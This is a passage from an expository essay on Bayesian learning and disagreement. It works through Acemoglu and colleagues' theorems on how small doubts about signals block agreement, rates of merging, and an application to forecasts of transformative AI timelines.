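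Let ε be the doubt and λ the width of the range that each person favours, both 0.01 here. For a good hotel, Ben's density is ε + (1 − ε)/λ = 99.01 on shares between 0.755 and 0.765, and 0.01 everywhere else. For a bad hotel, the peak lies between 0.235 and 0.245.

After unlimited reviews, a person's final odds that the hotel is good are their prior odds times the ratio of their density for a good hotel to their density for a bad one, at the share they observe. If the share settles at 0.76, Ben's ratio is 99.01/0.01 = 9,901, so his odds rise from 1:2 to about 4,950:1. For Ana, 0.76 lies outside both ranges she favours, so her density there is 0.01 whether the hotel is good or bad. Her ratio is therefore 1, and her probability stays at two in three.

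| Long-run share of positive reviews | Ben: hotel is good | Ana: hotel is good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.9998 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| 0.74 | 0.333 | 0.99995 | 0.67 |
| 0.26 | 0.333 | 0.0002 | 0.33 |
| 0.24 | 0.00005 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| outside all four ranges | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.33 |

Liang points out that in this example the two people's final beliefs differ for every possible sequence of signals, which is a stronger result than a failure to guarantee agreement.

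Ana and Ben can both foresee this. Ben thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the share will land where he will learn the truth, and only about one chance in 5,000 that it will land in either of Ana's ranges. So he is almost sure that he will learn whether the hotel is good and that Ana will dismiss the same reviews as worthless. Ana is almost sure of the reverse. Each expects the gap between their opinions to grow, on average, from 0.33 at the start to about 0.55 in the end.

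### Why complete certainty worked better

Without the 1 per cent doubt and the half-point margins, Ana is completely certain of 74 per cent and Ben of 76. They still have different models, but they will agree about the hotel. If 760 of the first 1,000 reviews are positive, Ana can explain the extra 20 only by luck. But this result is far more likely for a good hotel than for a bad one, so her odds that the hotel is good rise by a factor of about 10²³⁶. Ben knows she will reason this way, so he expects her to reach the right conclusion even though he thinks her figure is wrong.

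A small doubt gives Ana another explanation for the surprise, namely that reviews are worthless. This explanation starts with a probability of only 1 per cent, but it wins in the end. With enough reviews, the chance that luck alone could turn 74 per cent into 76 becomes as small as one likes, while the chance that worthless reviews would produce about 76 per cent does not shrink in the same way. (Until the record is long enough to tell the two figures apart, Ana goes on treating the reviews as informative, so the disagreement may take a long time to appear.)

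The example assumes that Ana and Ben know each other's priors and models. It also assumes that nobody changes an opinion merely because someone else holds a different one, so Ben doesn't take the figure of 74 per cent more seriously on learning that Ana expects it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) make this second assumption in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier version of the work, because they want to know whether evidence alone would give people a common prior.

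### The general results

In a standard model, each person is certain how often each signal appears in each state. Acemoglu and colleagues approach such a model through a sequence of models, numbered m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in which people are less certain. In each of these models, every person assigns positive density to every possible set of frequencies, but as m grows, nearly all of the probability gathers around the frequencies in the standard model.

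Their Theorem 1 concerns one person at a time. If Ana expects different signal frequencies in different states, then as m grows, the probability she assigns to ending up nearly certain of the true state goes to 1. This holds whatever the true state is and however strictly we define "nearly".

To prove this, suppose the hotel is good. Call a share unconvincing if it is close to the one Ana expects but her density for it if the hotel is bad is at least one hundredth of her density for it if the hotel is good. She becomes ever surer that a bad hotel would get a quite different share, so her probability of seeing an unconvincing share if the hotel is bad shrinks to zero. Her probability of seeing one if the hotel is good is at most a hundred times as large, so it shrinks to zero too. The same argument works for any other fraction in place of one hundredth.

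By Theorem 2, for every standard model, doubts about the signals can shrink to zero in such a way that each person's probability that their final opinions will differ by more than some fixed amount approaches 1. If the two people have different priors for the state, the doubts can be chosen so that their final opinions stay more than a fixed amount apart at every long-run frequency of signals, including those that neither person expects.

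The theorem applies to any finite number of states and signals, and to standard models in which both people are certain of the same frequencies. In the hotel example, it is enough to lower Ben's figure towards 75 per cent and raise Ana's towards it, while shrinking both the doubt and the width of the favoured range in proportion.

| Doubt ε and width λ | Ben's figure | Ana's figure | Chance each gives to learning the truth | Final gap each expects |
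|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.990 | 0.553 |
| 0.001 | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.999 | 0.555 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7501 | 0.7499 | 0.9999 | 0.556 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

In the second-to-last row, Ana and Ben differ by one part in 5,000 about how reviews work and are 99.99 per cent sure of their models. Nobody could distinguish them from the people in the last row by asking a few questions. Yet the gap they expect has not shrunk as their doubts have, and it falls to zero only when the doubts disappear.

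They also do not need to disagree about the hotel at the start. If both begin with a probability of one half, each expects to become nearly certain while the other stays at one half.

A different kind of doubt can cause greater disagreement. In another example from the 2006 version, each person suspects that if reviews do not behave as expected, they probably point the wrong way. This suspicion has a density of, say, 0.01, and the alternative, that reviews point the right way but at an unexpected rate, has a density of 0.0001. If the share settles at 74 per cent, Ana becomes nearly certain that the hotel is good. Ben did not expect that share, so he concludes that the reviews are misleading, and his probability that the hotel is good drops from 33 per cent to about half of 1 per cent. Their opinions are then almost as far apart as they could be, and before reading any reviews, each had been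 nearly certain of an outcome of this kind.

### Should more praise ever count against a hotel?

In the first example, Ben is almost certain that the hotel is good when 76 per cent of the reviews are positive, but at 80 per cent his confidence falls back to one in three. A natural objection is that if positive reviews are evidence for a good hotel, more of them should never make Ben less confident.

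Acemoglu and colleagues reply with a story about a university president deciding on a promotion in an unfamiliar field. The department head tells her that one journal publishes only exceptional work and another only minor contributions. The candidate has three papers in each, and the president approves. Two more papers in the better journal would make her more enthusiastic. But if the candidate had 20 papers in it, or 200, or 2,000, the president would at some point begin to doubt that the journal was so selective. Their weapons inspectors, who find radioactive residue in every part of a country, have the same reason to doubt their instruments.

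The reply shows that belief can reasonably fall when the evidence becomes too good to be true. It defends the hotel example less convincingly, because Ben loses all confidence in the reviews at 77 per cent, one point above the figure he expected. A president who expected three papers would be unlikely to lose all confidence in the journal after seeing four.

Part of the result fails without such reversals. Suppose a higher share of positive reviews never lowers anyone's probability that the hotel is good, and Ana needs a share of 74 per cent to be convinced that it is. Then 76 per cent will convince her too, so Ben, who expects 76 per cent from a good hotel, expects them both to learn that it is good. In each state, at least one of them now expects agreement.

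Theorem 3 shows that a weaker kind of fragility remains. It covers two states and two signals, and its proof uses people whose expectations differ for both good and bad hotels. Suppose Ben expects 76 per cent positive reviews if the hotel is good and 26 per cent if it is bad, while Ana expects 74 and 24. With ε and λ still at 0.01, each treats a share at or above their higher figure, or at or below their lower one, as evidence of roughly 10,000 to 1, and any share in between as uninformative.

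Ben then becomes convinced that the hotel is good if the share of positive reviews is above 75.5 per cent, and that it is bad if the share is below 26.5 per cent. For Ana, the thresholds are 73.5 and 24.5 per cent. A higher share never makes either of them less confident that the hotel is good.

If the hotel is good, Ana expects a share of 74 per cent, which will convince her that it is good but leave Ben's probability of that at one in three. If it is bad, she expects 24 per cent, which will convince them both that it is bad. She therefore expects a lasting disagreement only if the hotel is good, which she gives a probability of two in three. Ben expects one only if the hotel is bad, because a share of 26 per cent would convince him that it is bad but would not convince Ana. He gives a bad hotel a probability of two in three as well. In both cases the final gap between their probabilities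 would be about 0.67.

These probabilities stay near two in three however small the doubts become. Reintroducing a tiny doubt can therefore still prevent agreement, but Ana and Ben are no longer almost sure that it will.

### Which doubts are harmless?

Some doubts about the signals do not prevent eventual agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a good hotel's share of positive reviews lies in one range and a bad hotel's in another, and that the two ranges do not overlap. Even if they spread their probabilities over these ranges quite differently, each will be certain that both of them will learn the truth, because they only need to know which range the share falls in.

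Ana and Ben can still end up disagreeing if one of them sets too narrow a range. Suppose both are sure that a good hotel gets at least 75 per cent positive reviews. Ben thinks a bad one could get anything up to 25 per cent, but Ana is sure that it gets at most 1 per cent. If the share settles at 24.5 per cent, Ben becomes certain that the hotel is bad. Ana has ruled out 24.5 per cent for both kinds of hotel, so she has to attribute the record to chance. She becomes certain that the hotel is good, because a good hotel at 75 per cent is more likely to produce this record than a bad hotel at 1 per cent. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, who give this example using symbols instead of hotels, the problem disappears if Ana allows bad hotels a share of more than about 1.2 per cent.

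Theorem 4 gives a different test for people who rule out nothing. It takes the share that Ben expects from a good hotel and divides Ana's density for a bad hotel at that share by her density for a good one. The smaller this ratio, the more strongly the share would persuade Ana that the hotel is good. Agreement survives if the ratio goes to zero as her doubts shrink, and if the corresponding ratios for a bad hotel and with the two people's roles exchanged do too. As the doubts vanish, each person then becomes sure that the final gap will be as small as one likes. If the ratios all stay above zero, both people become sure of a lasting gap. If only some do, agreement still fails to survive, but at least one person may think agreement fairly likely.

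The theorem assumes that these ratios settle uniformly near the expected shares, which means roughly that they settle at the same pace at neighbouring shares. The first hotel example violates this condition. As the doubts shrink, the ratio at any fixed share eventually becomes 1, but the narrow ranges in which the reviews are overwhelming evidence remain and move closer to 75 and 25 per cent. Without uniformity, the test can give the wrong answer in either direction.

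### Thin tails and fat tails

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the test to a case where each person has a best guess for the share and allows for some error around it. As m grows, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m while its distribution keeps the same shape. Whether this doubt prevents agreement then depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error becomes large compared with its usual size.

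Suppose Ben expects a good hotel to get 80 per cent positive reviews and Ana expects 60. They expect the same shares of negative reviews from a bad hotel. If 80 per cent turn out to be positive, Ana's guess was wrong by 0.2 if the hotel is good. If it is bad, she expected 40 per cent positive reviews and was wrong by 0.4. Call the smaller error y and the larger one x. In general, y is the difference between the two people's figures and x is the sum of the figures minus 1. Ana's likelihood ratio in favour of a good hotel is

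f(my) / f(mx),

where f is the density of the error before it is shrunk. She finds 80 per cent convincing only if an error of 0.4 becomes vastly less likely than an error of 0.2 as both become large relative to the errors she usually expects.

With a normal distribution, this happens quickly because the ratio is exp(m²(x² − y²)/2), which grows without limit as m increases. With a power law, in which the density of a large error is proportional to its size raised to the power −α, the ratio is (x/y)^α for every m. Here, with α = 2, it is (0.4/0.2)² = 4, and shrinking the doubts does not increase it.

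The table shows the steps from Ana's even odds to her final probability that the hotel is good. The second column assumes normally distributed errors. The third assumes a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has power-law tails with α = 2.

| Scale of the errors (1/m) | Ana's final probability, normal errors | Ana's final probability, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.818 | 0.714 |
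| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.773 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.793 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.800 |

Ben saw the share he expected, so he ends up nearly certain in either case once the errors are small. With normal errors Ana joins him. With Cauchy errors she never gets past 0.80, so a gap of 0.20 remains. If both start at even odds, the limiting gap for a power law is

x^(−α) / (x^(−α) + y^(−α)).

For figures of 0.8 and 0.6 with α = 2, the gap is 6.25/(6.25 + 25) = 0.20. For figures of 0.75 and 0.65, x is still 0.4 but y is only 0.1, so the gap falls to 6.25/(6.25 + 100), or about 0.06. The gap goes to zero as the two figures approach each other.

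A person's beliefs about errors can easily have fat tails. Someone who is sure that errors follow a normal distribution, but unsure how large they usually are, must average over normal distributions of different widths. That average can have much fatter tails, and the t-distribution, which has power-law tails, arises this way. Someone whose beliefs have thin tails uses the reviews only to learn about the hotel, while someone whose beliefs have fat tails also uses them to learn about reviewing. The second person may learn more about reviewing than about the hotel when the share is surprising.

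Because of a misprint, the summary list in section 4.3 of the 2016 paper reverses the two cases, pairing power-law tails with agreement and thin tails with disagreement. The derivation above the list and the explanation below it are right, as is the corresponding result in Acemoglu and colleagues' 2006 version. A proposition in their 2008 draft has the same reversal, although that draft's abstract is correct. The introduction to the 2016 paper also wrongly lists the log-normal among the distributions with power-law tails. The log-normal density eventually falls faster than any power, so section 4.3 is right to group it with the normal.

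### How general is the fragility?

Theorem 2 shows that for every standard model, some small doubts prevent agreement, but not that all or even most do. If Ana and Ben both expected 75 per cent and had identical doubts, each would be 99 per cent sure that both would learn the truth, even though their priors for the hotel differ. The first example depends on a difference between their models as well as a doubt about them.

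The disagreement also depends on each person being extremely precise. Ana and Ben's figures are two points apart, but each favours a range only one point wide. If the ranges were five points wide, they would overlap, and each person would think there was about a 60 per cent chance that the reviews would convince them both. So blaming the disagreement on doubt alone is a little misleading. Ana and Ben are also overconfident, since each gives almost no weight to a figure that someone else with the same information finds nearly certain.

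The disagreement would nearly end if Ben moved 1 per cent of his probability from his own range to Ana's, and Ana did the same for him. If the share settles at 74 per cent, Ben's density is now 1.01 for a good hotel and still 0.01 for a bad one. The ratio of 101 raises his probability that the hotel is good from 33 per cent to 98 per cent, and Ana is almost certain. If the share settles at 76 per cent, Ana reaches 99.5 per cent. The original disagreement lasted because each spread their doubt evenly over all possible shares and set none aside for the one alternative they knew about, the other's range.

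With smoother doubts, such as the errors around a best guess, two people with similar expectations end up close to agreement. A result in the 2006 version shows that if the likelihood ratios settle uniformly to a continuous limit, a large disagreement can survive only if the two people expect very different figures. This makes the power-law case more worrying in practice, because it requires only that people with rather different expectations have fat-tailed doubts, not that anyone lose all faith in the reviews because of a tiny surprise.

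Whether doubt prevents agreement also depends on what the doubt is about. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, study signals that each come from a new source, drawn at random from a known mixture of good and bad sources. Suppose one reviewer in ten is an expert who always judges correctly and the others toss a coin. Nobody can tell which reviews come from experts, but a good hotel will still get 55 per cent positive reviews and a bad one 45 per cent, so enough reviews will show whether a hotel is good or bad.

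Not knowing the sources therefore only slows people down. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, with two states, two kinds of signal and no misleading sources, the extra data needed is at most proportional to 1/d, where d measures how far the average source is from being useless. Doubts about individual reviewers average out in this way, but a doubt about what fraction of all reviewers a hotel has paid does not, because the answer affects every review. All doubts in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues are of this second kind.

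Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, found that small doubts can also prevent agreement among people who share a prior. In their model, a listener hears a claim through many independent chains of people, and at each step the message may flip from "true" to "false" or back. Suppose each chain has 20 steps, and at each step a "true" message and a "false" message are both 10 per cent likely to flip. Then 50.6 per cent of the messages that arrive will support the claim if it is true, and 49.4 per cent if it is false. A listener who knows the flip rates can work out whether the claim is true by consulting enough chains.

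If flips towards "true" happened 11 per cent of the time and flips towards "false" 9 per cent, the two shares would be 55.5 and 54.4 per cent. Changing each flip rate by one point therefore moves the share about four times as far as changing whether the claim is true. A listener who thinks the rates could lie anywhere in this region cannot tell how much of the support is due to the truth and how much to the flipping, however many chains they consult. Jackson and colleagues prove that, in the limit as the chains grow longer, such a listener learns nothing. People who share a prior but are at different distances from the sources can therefore end up with different opinions.

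Unlike Ana and Ben, who each expect to learn the truth and expect the other to miss it, these listeners know that they cannot learn it themselves. But in both models, even unlimited signals don't settle the question, because a small uncertainty affects all of them together. In the relay model, a small uncertainty can be enough because so little of the original message survives 20 retellings.

### Waiting for the other person to be wrong

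Expecting to disagree can change what people do long before the evidence arrives. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a sale. Suppose Ben owns a ticket that will pay £900 if an official inspection finds the hotel good, and nothing otherwise. He thinks the chance of a good result is one in three, so the ticket is worth £300 to him. Ana thinks the chance is two in three, so it is worth £600 to her. She can make him one take-it-or-leave-it offer now, and another after they have both read an endless run of reviews but before the inspection.

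If both are certain how reviews work, Ana offers £300 at once, Ben accepts, and she expects a profit of £300. She would gain nothing by waiting, because the reviews would show them both whether the ticket was worth £900 or nothing, and Ben would then sell it only for what it was worth.

If Ana and Ben have the tiny doubts of the first example, Ana will wait rather than buy today. She thinks there is a two in three chance that the hotel is good. She is almost sure that, if it is, the reviews will convince her but not change Ben's mind, so he will still sell for £300 a ticket that she then values at nearly £900. If the reviews convince her that the hotel is bad, she will keep her money. Her expected profit from waiting is therefore about 2/3 × £600 = £400, more than the £300 she could expect from buying today.

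Ana would prefer to wait whatever their priors, as long as she was more optimistic than Ben and neither was certain. Let a be Ana's prior probability that the hotel is good and b be Ben's. As a fraction of the ticket's full payment, she expects to earn a − b by buying now and about a(1 − b) by waiting, which is larger by b(1 − a).

Ben has no reason to refuse the later offer. He knows that Ana makes it only because the reviews have convinced her, but he has read the same reviews and thinks she has misread them. He still considers £300 a fair price.

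In earlier models of speculation, such as Michael Harrison and David Kreps's 1978 model, people with different priors trade early because shared information will bring their valuations together and remove the reason to trade. Ana instead delays the purchase because she expects the information to drive their valuations further apart.

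## How long does agreement take, and can it come and then go?

Ana planned to wait for an endless run of reviews before buying Ben's ticket, but no one can finish reading one. The merging theorems describe only what happens in the limit, so two people can meet every condition and still disagree when they have to decide.

### How fast the sceptic and the optimist merge

QuantEcon works out how quickly opinions merge for Ben, the sceptic with the Beta(1,8) prior, and Ana, the optimist with the Beta(8,1) prior. After n flips, both posteriors are close to normal curves with the same standard deviation s, and their centres are 7/(n + 9) apart. Since the long-run share of heads reveals the coin's bias, the distance between Ana's and Ben's forecasts of the whole future equals the distance between their posteriors.

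For two such curves with centres δ apart, the distance is the area of a strip at the middle of one curve, δ wide and about as tall as the curve's peak. The peak has height 1/(s√(2π)). If the coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time, s is about 0.477/√n, so the distance is roughly

(7/n) × √n / (0.477 × 2.507) = 5.85/√n.

The table compares this formula with the exact average over all the records such a coin could produce.

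| Flips | Gap for the next flip | Distance for the whole future | 5.85/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 | 0.585 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 | 0.262 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

Because of the square root, Ana and Ben need four times as many flips to halve the distance. Their forecasts for the next flip are within 0.01 of each other after 691 flips, but their forecasts for the whole future take about 340,000 flips to get that close.

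Two people's forecasts for the next flip depend only on the means of their posteriors, and the gap between those means shrinks like 1/n. Their disagreement about the whole future depends on the size of that gap relative to the width of the posteriors. Because the width shrinks like 1/√n, this ratio shrinks only like 1/√n.

Forecasts over intermediate periods fall in between. After 600 flips, the distance is 0.011 for the next flip, about 0.07 for the next 60 flips taken together, 0.17 for the next 600 and 0.22 for the next 6,000. Luck averages out over a longer stretch, so the forecasts reflect more of the disagreement about the bias.

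### When one person's prior is thin

A bias of 0.65 is a fairly easy case. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins, drawing each bias from Ben's prior, which favours coins that seldom land heads. The mean distance was 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. Over the same interval, the share of coins with a distance below 0.30 rose from 14 to 68 per cent. The five coins for which agreement was slowest all had biases below 0.004.

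Ana's prior density, 8p⁷, is tiny when p is near 0. She reasons as if she had already seen seven more heads than Ben, and a coin that rarely lands heads takes many flips to produce enough real heads to outweigh those seven. Suppose a coin with a bias of 0.001 lands heads twice in 2,000 flips. Ana now gives heads a probability of 10/2,009, or 0.005, on the next flip, and Ben gives it 3/2,009, or 0.0015. These probabilities differ by only about 0.0035, but Ana thinks heads are more than three times as common as Ben does, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is about 0.86.

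For a general bias p, the distance after n flips is approximately 7/√(2πnp(1 − p)). Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 3,400 flips when the bias is 0.65 and about 780,000 when it is 0.001. Ana gives a bias below 0.01 a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶. Absolute continuity requires only that this probability not be zero, but the time to merge depends heavily on how small it is.

### Rates that hold more generally

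*The speed of rational learning* (Sandroni and Smorodinsky, 1999) gives the most general result on speed. If someone's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive true probability, their forecasts of the near future approach the true ones at the rate 1/√t, where t is the number of observations so far. This condition is absolute continuity, as in Blackwell and Dubins, with the truth in Ben's place. The result holds "with density one", meaning at all dates except some whose share of the total shrinks to zero. The paper also proves a converse, that absolute continuity must hold if the forecasts come together at the faster rate 1/t, and both rates are sharp.

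Vovk's betting result helps to explain the first rate. Sceptic bets one sum of money against Ana's forecasts and another against Ben's, and can keep the product of the two sums at or above e^S, where S is the sum of the squared distances between Ana's and Ben's next-observation forecasts. Ben is certain that the sum bet against him stays bounded, because he considers those bets fair. Ana is equally certain about the sum bet against her, and Ben gives probability zero to every event to which she gives probability zero. He is therefore certain that both sums stay bounded, and so that S is finite. If their forecasts differed by more than ε/√t at a lasting share of dates, for some fixed ε, S would grow without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

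A rate like this still doesn't tell us when the fast phase begins. We can get a finite bound if Ana gives Ben's whole theory some definite weight w in her prior. Her probability for any record is then at least w times his, so the likelihood ratio in favour of his theory can never exceed 1/w. Ben's expectation of the log of that ratio is the expected sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between his forecasts and hers, one for each observation. Each divergence is at least twice the squared distance (this is Pinsker's inequality). So, by Ben's reckoning,

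expected sum of squared distances ≤ ½ log(1/w).

If Ana gives Ben's theory a weight of one in a thousand, the bound is about 3.5, so Ben expects their forecasts of the next observation to differ by 0.1 or more on at most 345 occasions, however long they watch. If she gives it one in a million, that limit only doubles, to 690.

This is encouraging, but the bound is a number of observations, not years, and the occasions can come at any time. The two people who disagreed only about whether transformative AI would arrive in 2040 had just one such occasion, and they had to wait until 2040 for it.

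### Moving apart on the way to agreement

Even when two people are sure to agree in the end, they may expect the next observation to increase their disagreement. QuantEcon shows this with five possible outcomes. Ana gives each a probability of 0.2. Ben agrees with her on outcomes 2, 3 and 4, but gives outcome 1 a probability of 0 and outcome 5 a probability of 0.4. The distance between their probability distributions is 0.2.

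They first learn whether the outcome is one of the first two or one of the last three. If it is one of the first two, Ben is certain of outcome 2 while Ana is evenly split, so the distance is 0.5. If it is one of the last three, Ben gives outcome 5 a probability of 1/2 and Ana gives it 1/3, so the distance is 1/6. Ben thinks there is a 0.2 chance of the first case. He therefore expects a distance of

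0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.233.

Ana gives the first case a probability of 0.4 and expects a distance of 0.3. A second observation then reveals the outcome, and the distance drops to zero.

At the start, Ana and Ben assign the same probabilities except that Ben gives outcome 1 0.2 less than Ana does and outcome 5 0.2 more. The first observation puts those two outcomes in separate groups, and Ana and Ben disagree within either group. This doesn't happen with the sceptic and the optimist, at least early on. QuantEcon checked every possible record of fewer than 400 flips and found that both always expected the next flip to bring them closer.

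People who hold the same opinion with different confidence can also drift apart as they see the same evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect a coin to land heads half the time, but Ana is as confident as if she had seen 10 earlier flips, and Ben as if he had seen 500. The coin then lands heads 56 times in 70 flips. Ana's forecast for the next flip rises to 61/80, or 0.76, while Ben's rises only to 306/570, or 0.54. Their forecasts started out equal and are now 0.23 apart. If the share of heads stays at 80 per cent, the gap will shrink to 0.02 after 7,000 flips.

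*Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures* (Catalano and Lavenant, 2023) studies this effect for Dirichlet-process priors, which extend the Beta prior from a coin's bias to a whole unknown distribution. If one person's prior carries as much weight as α earlier observations and the other's as much as β, the gap between their forecasts tends to peak after about √(αβ) observations, which is 71 in the coin example. In simulations with α = 10, the peak came after about 34 observations for β = 50, 42 for β = 100 and 64 for β = 500.

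After that, the opinions merge at the rate 1/n, whatever the data. This is faster than the coin's 1/√n because Catalano and Lavenant use a different distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one opinion into the other. Total variation distance would help little here, since two of these priors can be mutually singular just because one person is more confident.

Even by this more forgiving measure, opinions need not merge if new kinds of observation keep appearing. Suppose Ana and Ben record the species of each animal they see. Ana has a Dirichlet-process prior with α = 1, so after 1,000 animals she gives the next one about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a new species. Ben uses a related prior that subtracts 0.3 from the count of each species seen and reserves it for new ones. If the 1,000 animals belong to 50 species, he puts the chance at about 0.3 × 50/1,000, or 1.5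 per cent. If they all belong to different species, he puts it at about 30 per cent, and the gap between him and Ana will persist for as long as each new animal belongs to a new species.

### Agreement that does not last

In these examples, people move apart and later agree. If they have small doubts about the signals, they can instead nearly agree at first and move apart later. Acemoglu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that if two people would eventually agree when certain how signals work, near-agreement can still last a long time when they have tiny doubts. For any small gap and any length of time, there is some number of observations after which each person expects their opinions to stay within that gap for at least that long, provided the doubts are small enough.

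The proof first removes the doubts. Without them, the expected gap shrinks to zero, so it eventually stays below half the chosen gap. The proof then puts the doubts back. A fixed number of observations can produce only finitely many records, and small enough doubts barely change the probability of any of them. So over any finite stretch, small enough doubts raise the expected gap by less than the other half. But no single level of doubt is small enough for every stretch, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a small gap in the limit.

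In the hotel example, Ben, who starts at one in three, is 99 per cent sure that a good hotel gets about 76 per cent positive reviews. Ana, who starts at two in three, is 99 per cent sure that the figure is about 74 per cent. The table uses a record in which exactly 76 per cent of the reviews are positive.

| Reviews | Ben: hotel is good | Ana: hotel is good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
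| 100 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.33 |

With only the first hundred reviews, luck could easily move the share by four points, so 76 per cent fits Ana's figure about as well as Ben's, and both conclude that the hotel is good. After 10,000 reviews, luck typically moves the share by less than half a point. Ana can now see that her figure is wrong, so she turns to her other explanation, that reviews are worthless. By 20,000 reviews, her opinion of the hotel has returned to where it began.

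Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the expected gap for people with these priors, setting both the doubt and the width of the favoured range to 1/m. It falls at first and later climbs towards 5/9. To see where 5/9 comes from, take Ana's point of view when the doubts are tiny. She is almost sure that she will learn the truth and that Ben will stay at 1/3. If the hotel is good, which she gives a probability of 2/3, she will end up near 1 and the gap will be 2/3. If it is bad, she will end up near 0 and the gap will be 1/3. So she expects a gap of

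2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

Ben gets the same answer, because he gives a bad hotel a probability of 2/3 and expects Ana to stay at 2/3.

With m near 1,000, the expected gap begins to climb rapidly after only about 30 observations, which is surprisingly early for people who are 99.9 per cent sure of their models. The timing depends on how far apart their expected shares are, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not state for this calculation. If Ana expected 90 per cent positive reviews from a good hotel and 10 per cent from a bad one, 18 positive reviews out of 30 would make her think that reviews were probably worthless. If she expected 74.9 per cent from a good hotel and saw a steady 75.1, she would need about 1.9 million reviews before her likelihood ratio for a good hotel fell to 2.

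People whose models are very similar may never see enough evidence for their opinions to diverge, so only their near-agreement in the medium run matters. When the models differ more, agreement after a hundred observations is weak evidence that they will still agree after ten thousand.

### When observations are not independent

The figures for coins and hotels assume that observations are independent once the state is fixed. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem holds without this assumption, but dependence can make merging much slower.

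If good hotels are known to get 60 per cent positive reviews and bad ones 40, an independent positive review has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Now suppose each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of simply repeating the previous review, and otherwise judges independently. The long-run shares do not change, but a positive review that follows another positive one has a likelihood ratio of only

(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92/0.88 = 1.05,

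because it would probably have appeared whether the hotel was good or bad. On average, about nine of these reviews provide as much evidence as one independent review. For a likelihood ratio of 1,000, Ana and Ben would typically need around 780 reviews instead of 85.

Copying of this kind slows agreement by a constant factor, but an error that all the observations share can stop it altogether. If every pair of n measurements has a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of

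n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent measurements. With r = 0.1, a hundred measurements count as 9.2 and a thousand as 9.9, and no number of them can count as more than 10, because averaging does not remove the shared error. A difference in priors then continues to matter.

Ana and Ben may also disagree about how dependent the observations are. If ten positive reviews appear and Ana thinks ten guests wrote them independently, she multiplies her odds that the hotel is good by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If Ben thinks nine of the guests copied the first, he multiplies his odds by only 1.5. If Ana was already more confident than Ben, the ten reviews can leave them further apart.

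## Do the theorems apply to forecasts of transformative AI?

None of the merging theorems is about AI, so to apply them to timelines we have to match their terms to parts of the dispute. Neither Blackwell and Dubins nor Acemoglu and colleagues proved the conclusions we reach this way.

| In the theorems | In the dispute about timelines |
|---|---|
| Signals | Benchmark scores, the length of task that AI systems can complete, AI companies' revenue, the share of AI research that AI does |
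| State | How near these results bring transformative AI |
| Signal distribution | How probable each result would be if transformative AI were near, and if it were far off |
| Future observation | The date of arrival, if people can check it |

*Change My View?* (2026), a paper on persuasion in online discussion, uses Nielsen and Stewart's term "optimistic thesis" for the hope that rational people who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. In a dispute over timelines, this depends a lot on whether Ana and Ben disagree about the date itself or about what this year's results show about it.

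### An arrival date is a future observation

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on a test that anyone could apply at the end of each year to tell whether transformative AI has arrived. The date is then part of the sequence of observations, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to it just as it does to coin flips.

The theorem's condition is also much easier to meet here than for coin flips. If forecasters record only whether transformative AI has arrived yet, the possible histories are arrival in the first year, arrival in the second, and so on, plus "never". These can be put in a single list, so a person can give each a positive probability. Two people who do so meet the condition in both directions.

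Real forecasters seem to come close to this. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known statement of short timelines. Yet according to MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, nobody associated with the scenario puts the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95 per cent. On the other side, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did, but they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong.

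The easiest possibility to overlook is that transformative AI never comes. If Ben gives this a probability of 0.1 and Ana gives it zero, their opinions will not merge in a world where it is true. Ben would become nearly sure that transformative AI was not coming, and Ana would go on expecting it.

Merging works well in the following case. Ana and Ben agree that the world is either fast or slow. If transformative AI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in any given year is 20 per cent in a fast world and 2 per cent in a slow one. Ana gives the fast world a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. Each year without arrival multiplies both people's odds of a fast world by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82.

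| Years without arrival | Ana: fast world | Ben: fast world | Ana: arrival next year | Ben: arrival next year | Distance between timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.056 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.026 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.04 |

The last column is the total variation distance between their forecasts of the arrival date. After twenty uneventful years the forecasts hardly differ, even though the forecasters only had to agree on the two rates.

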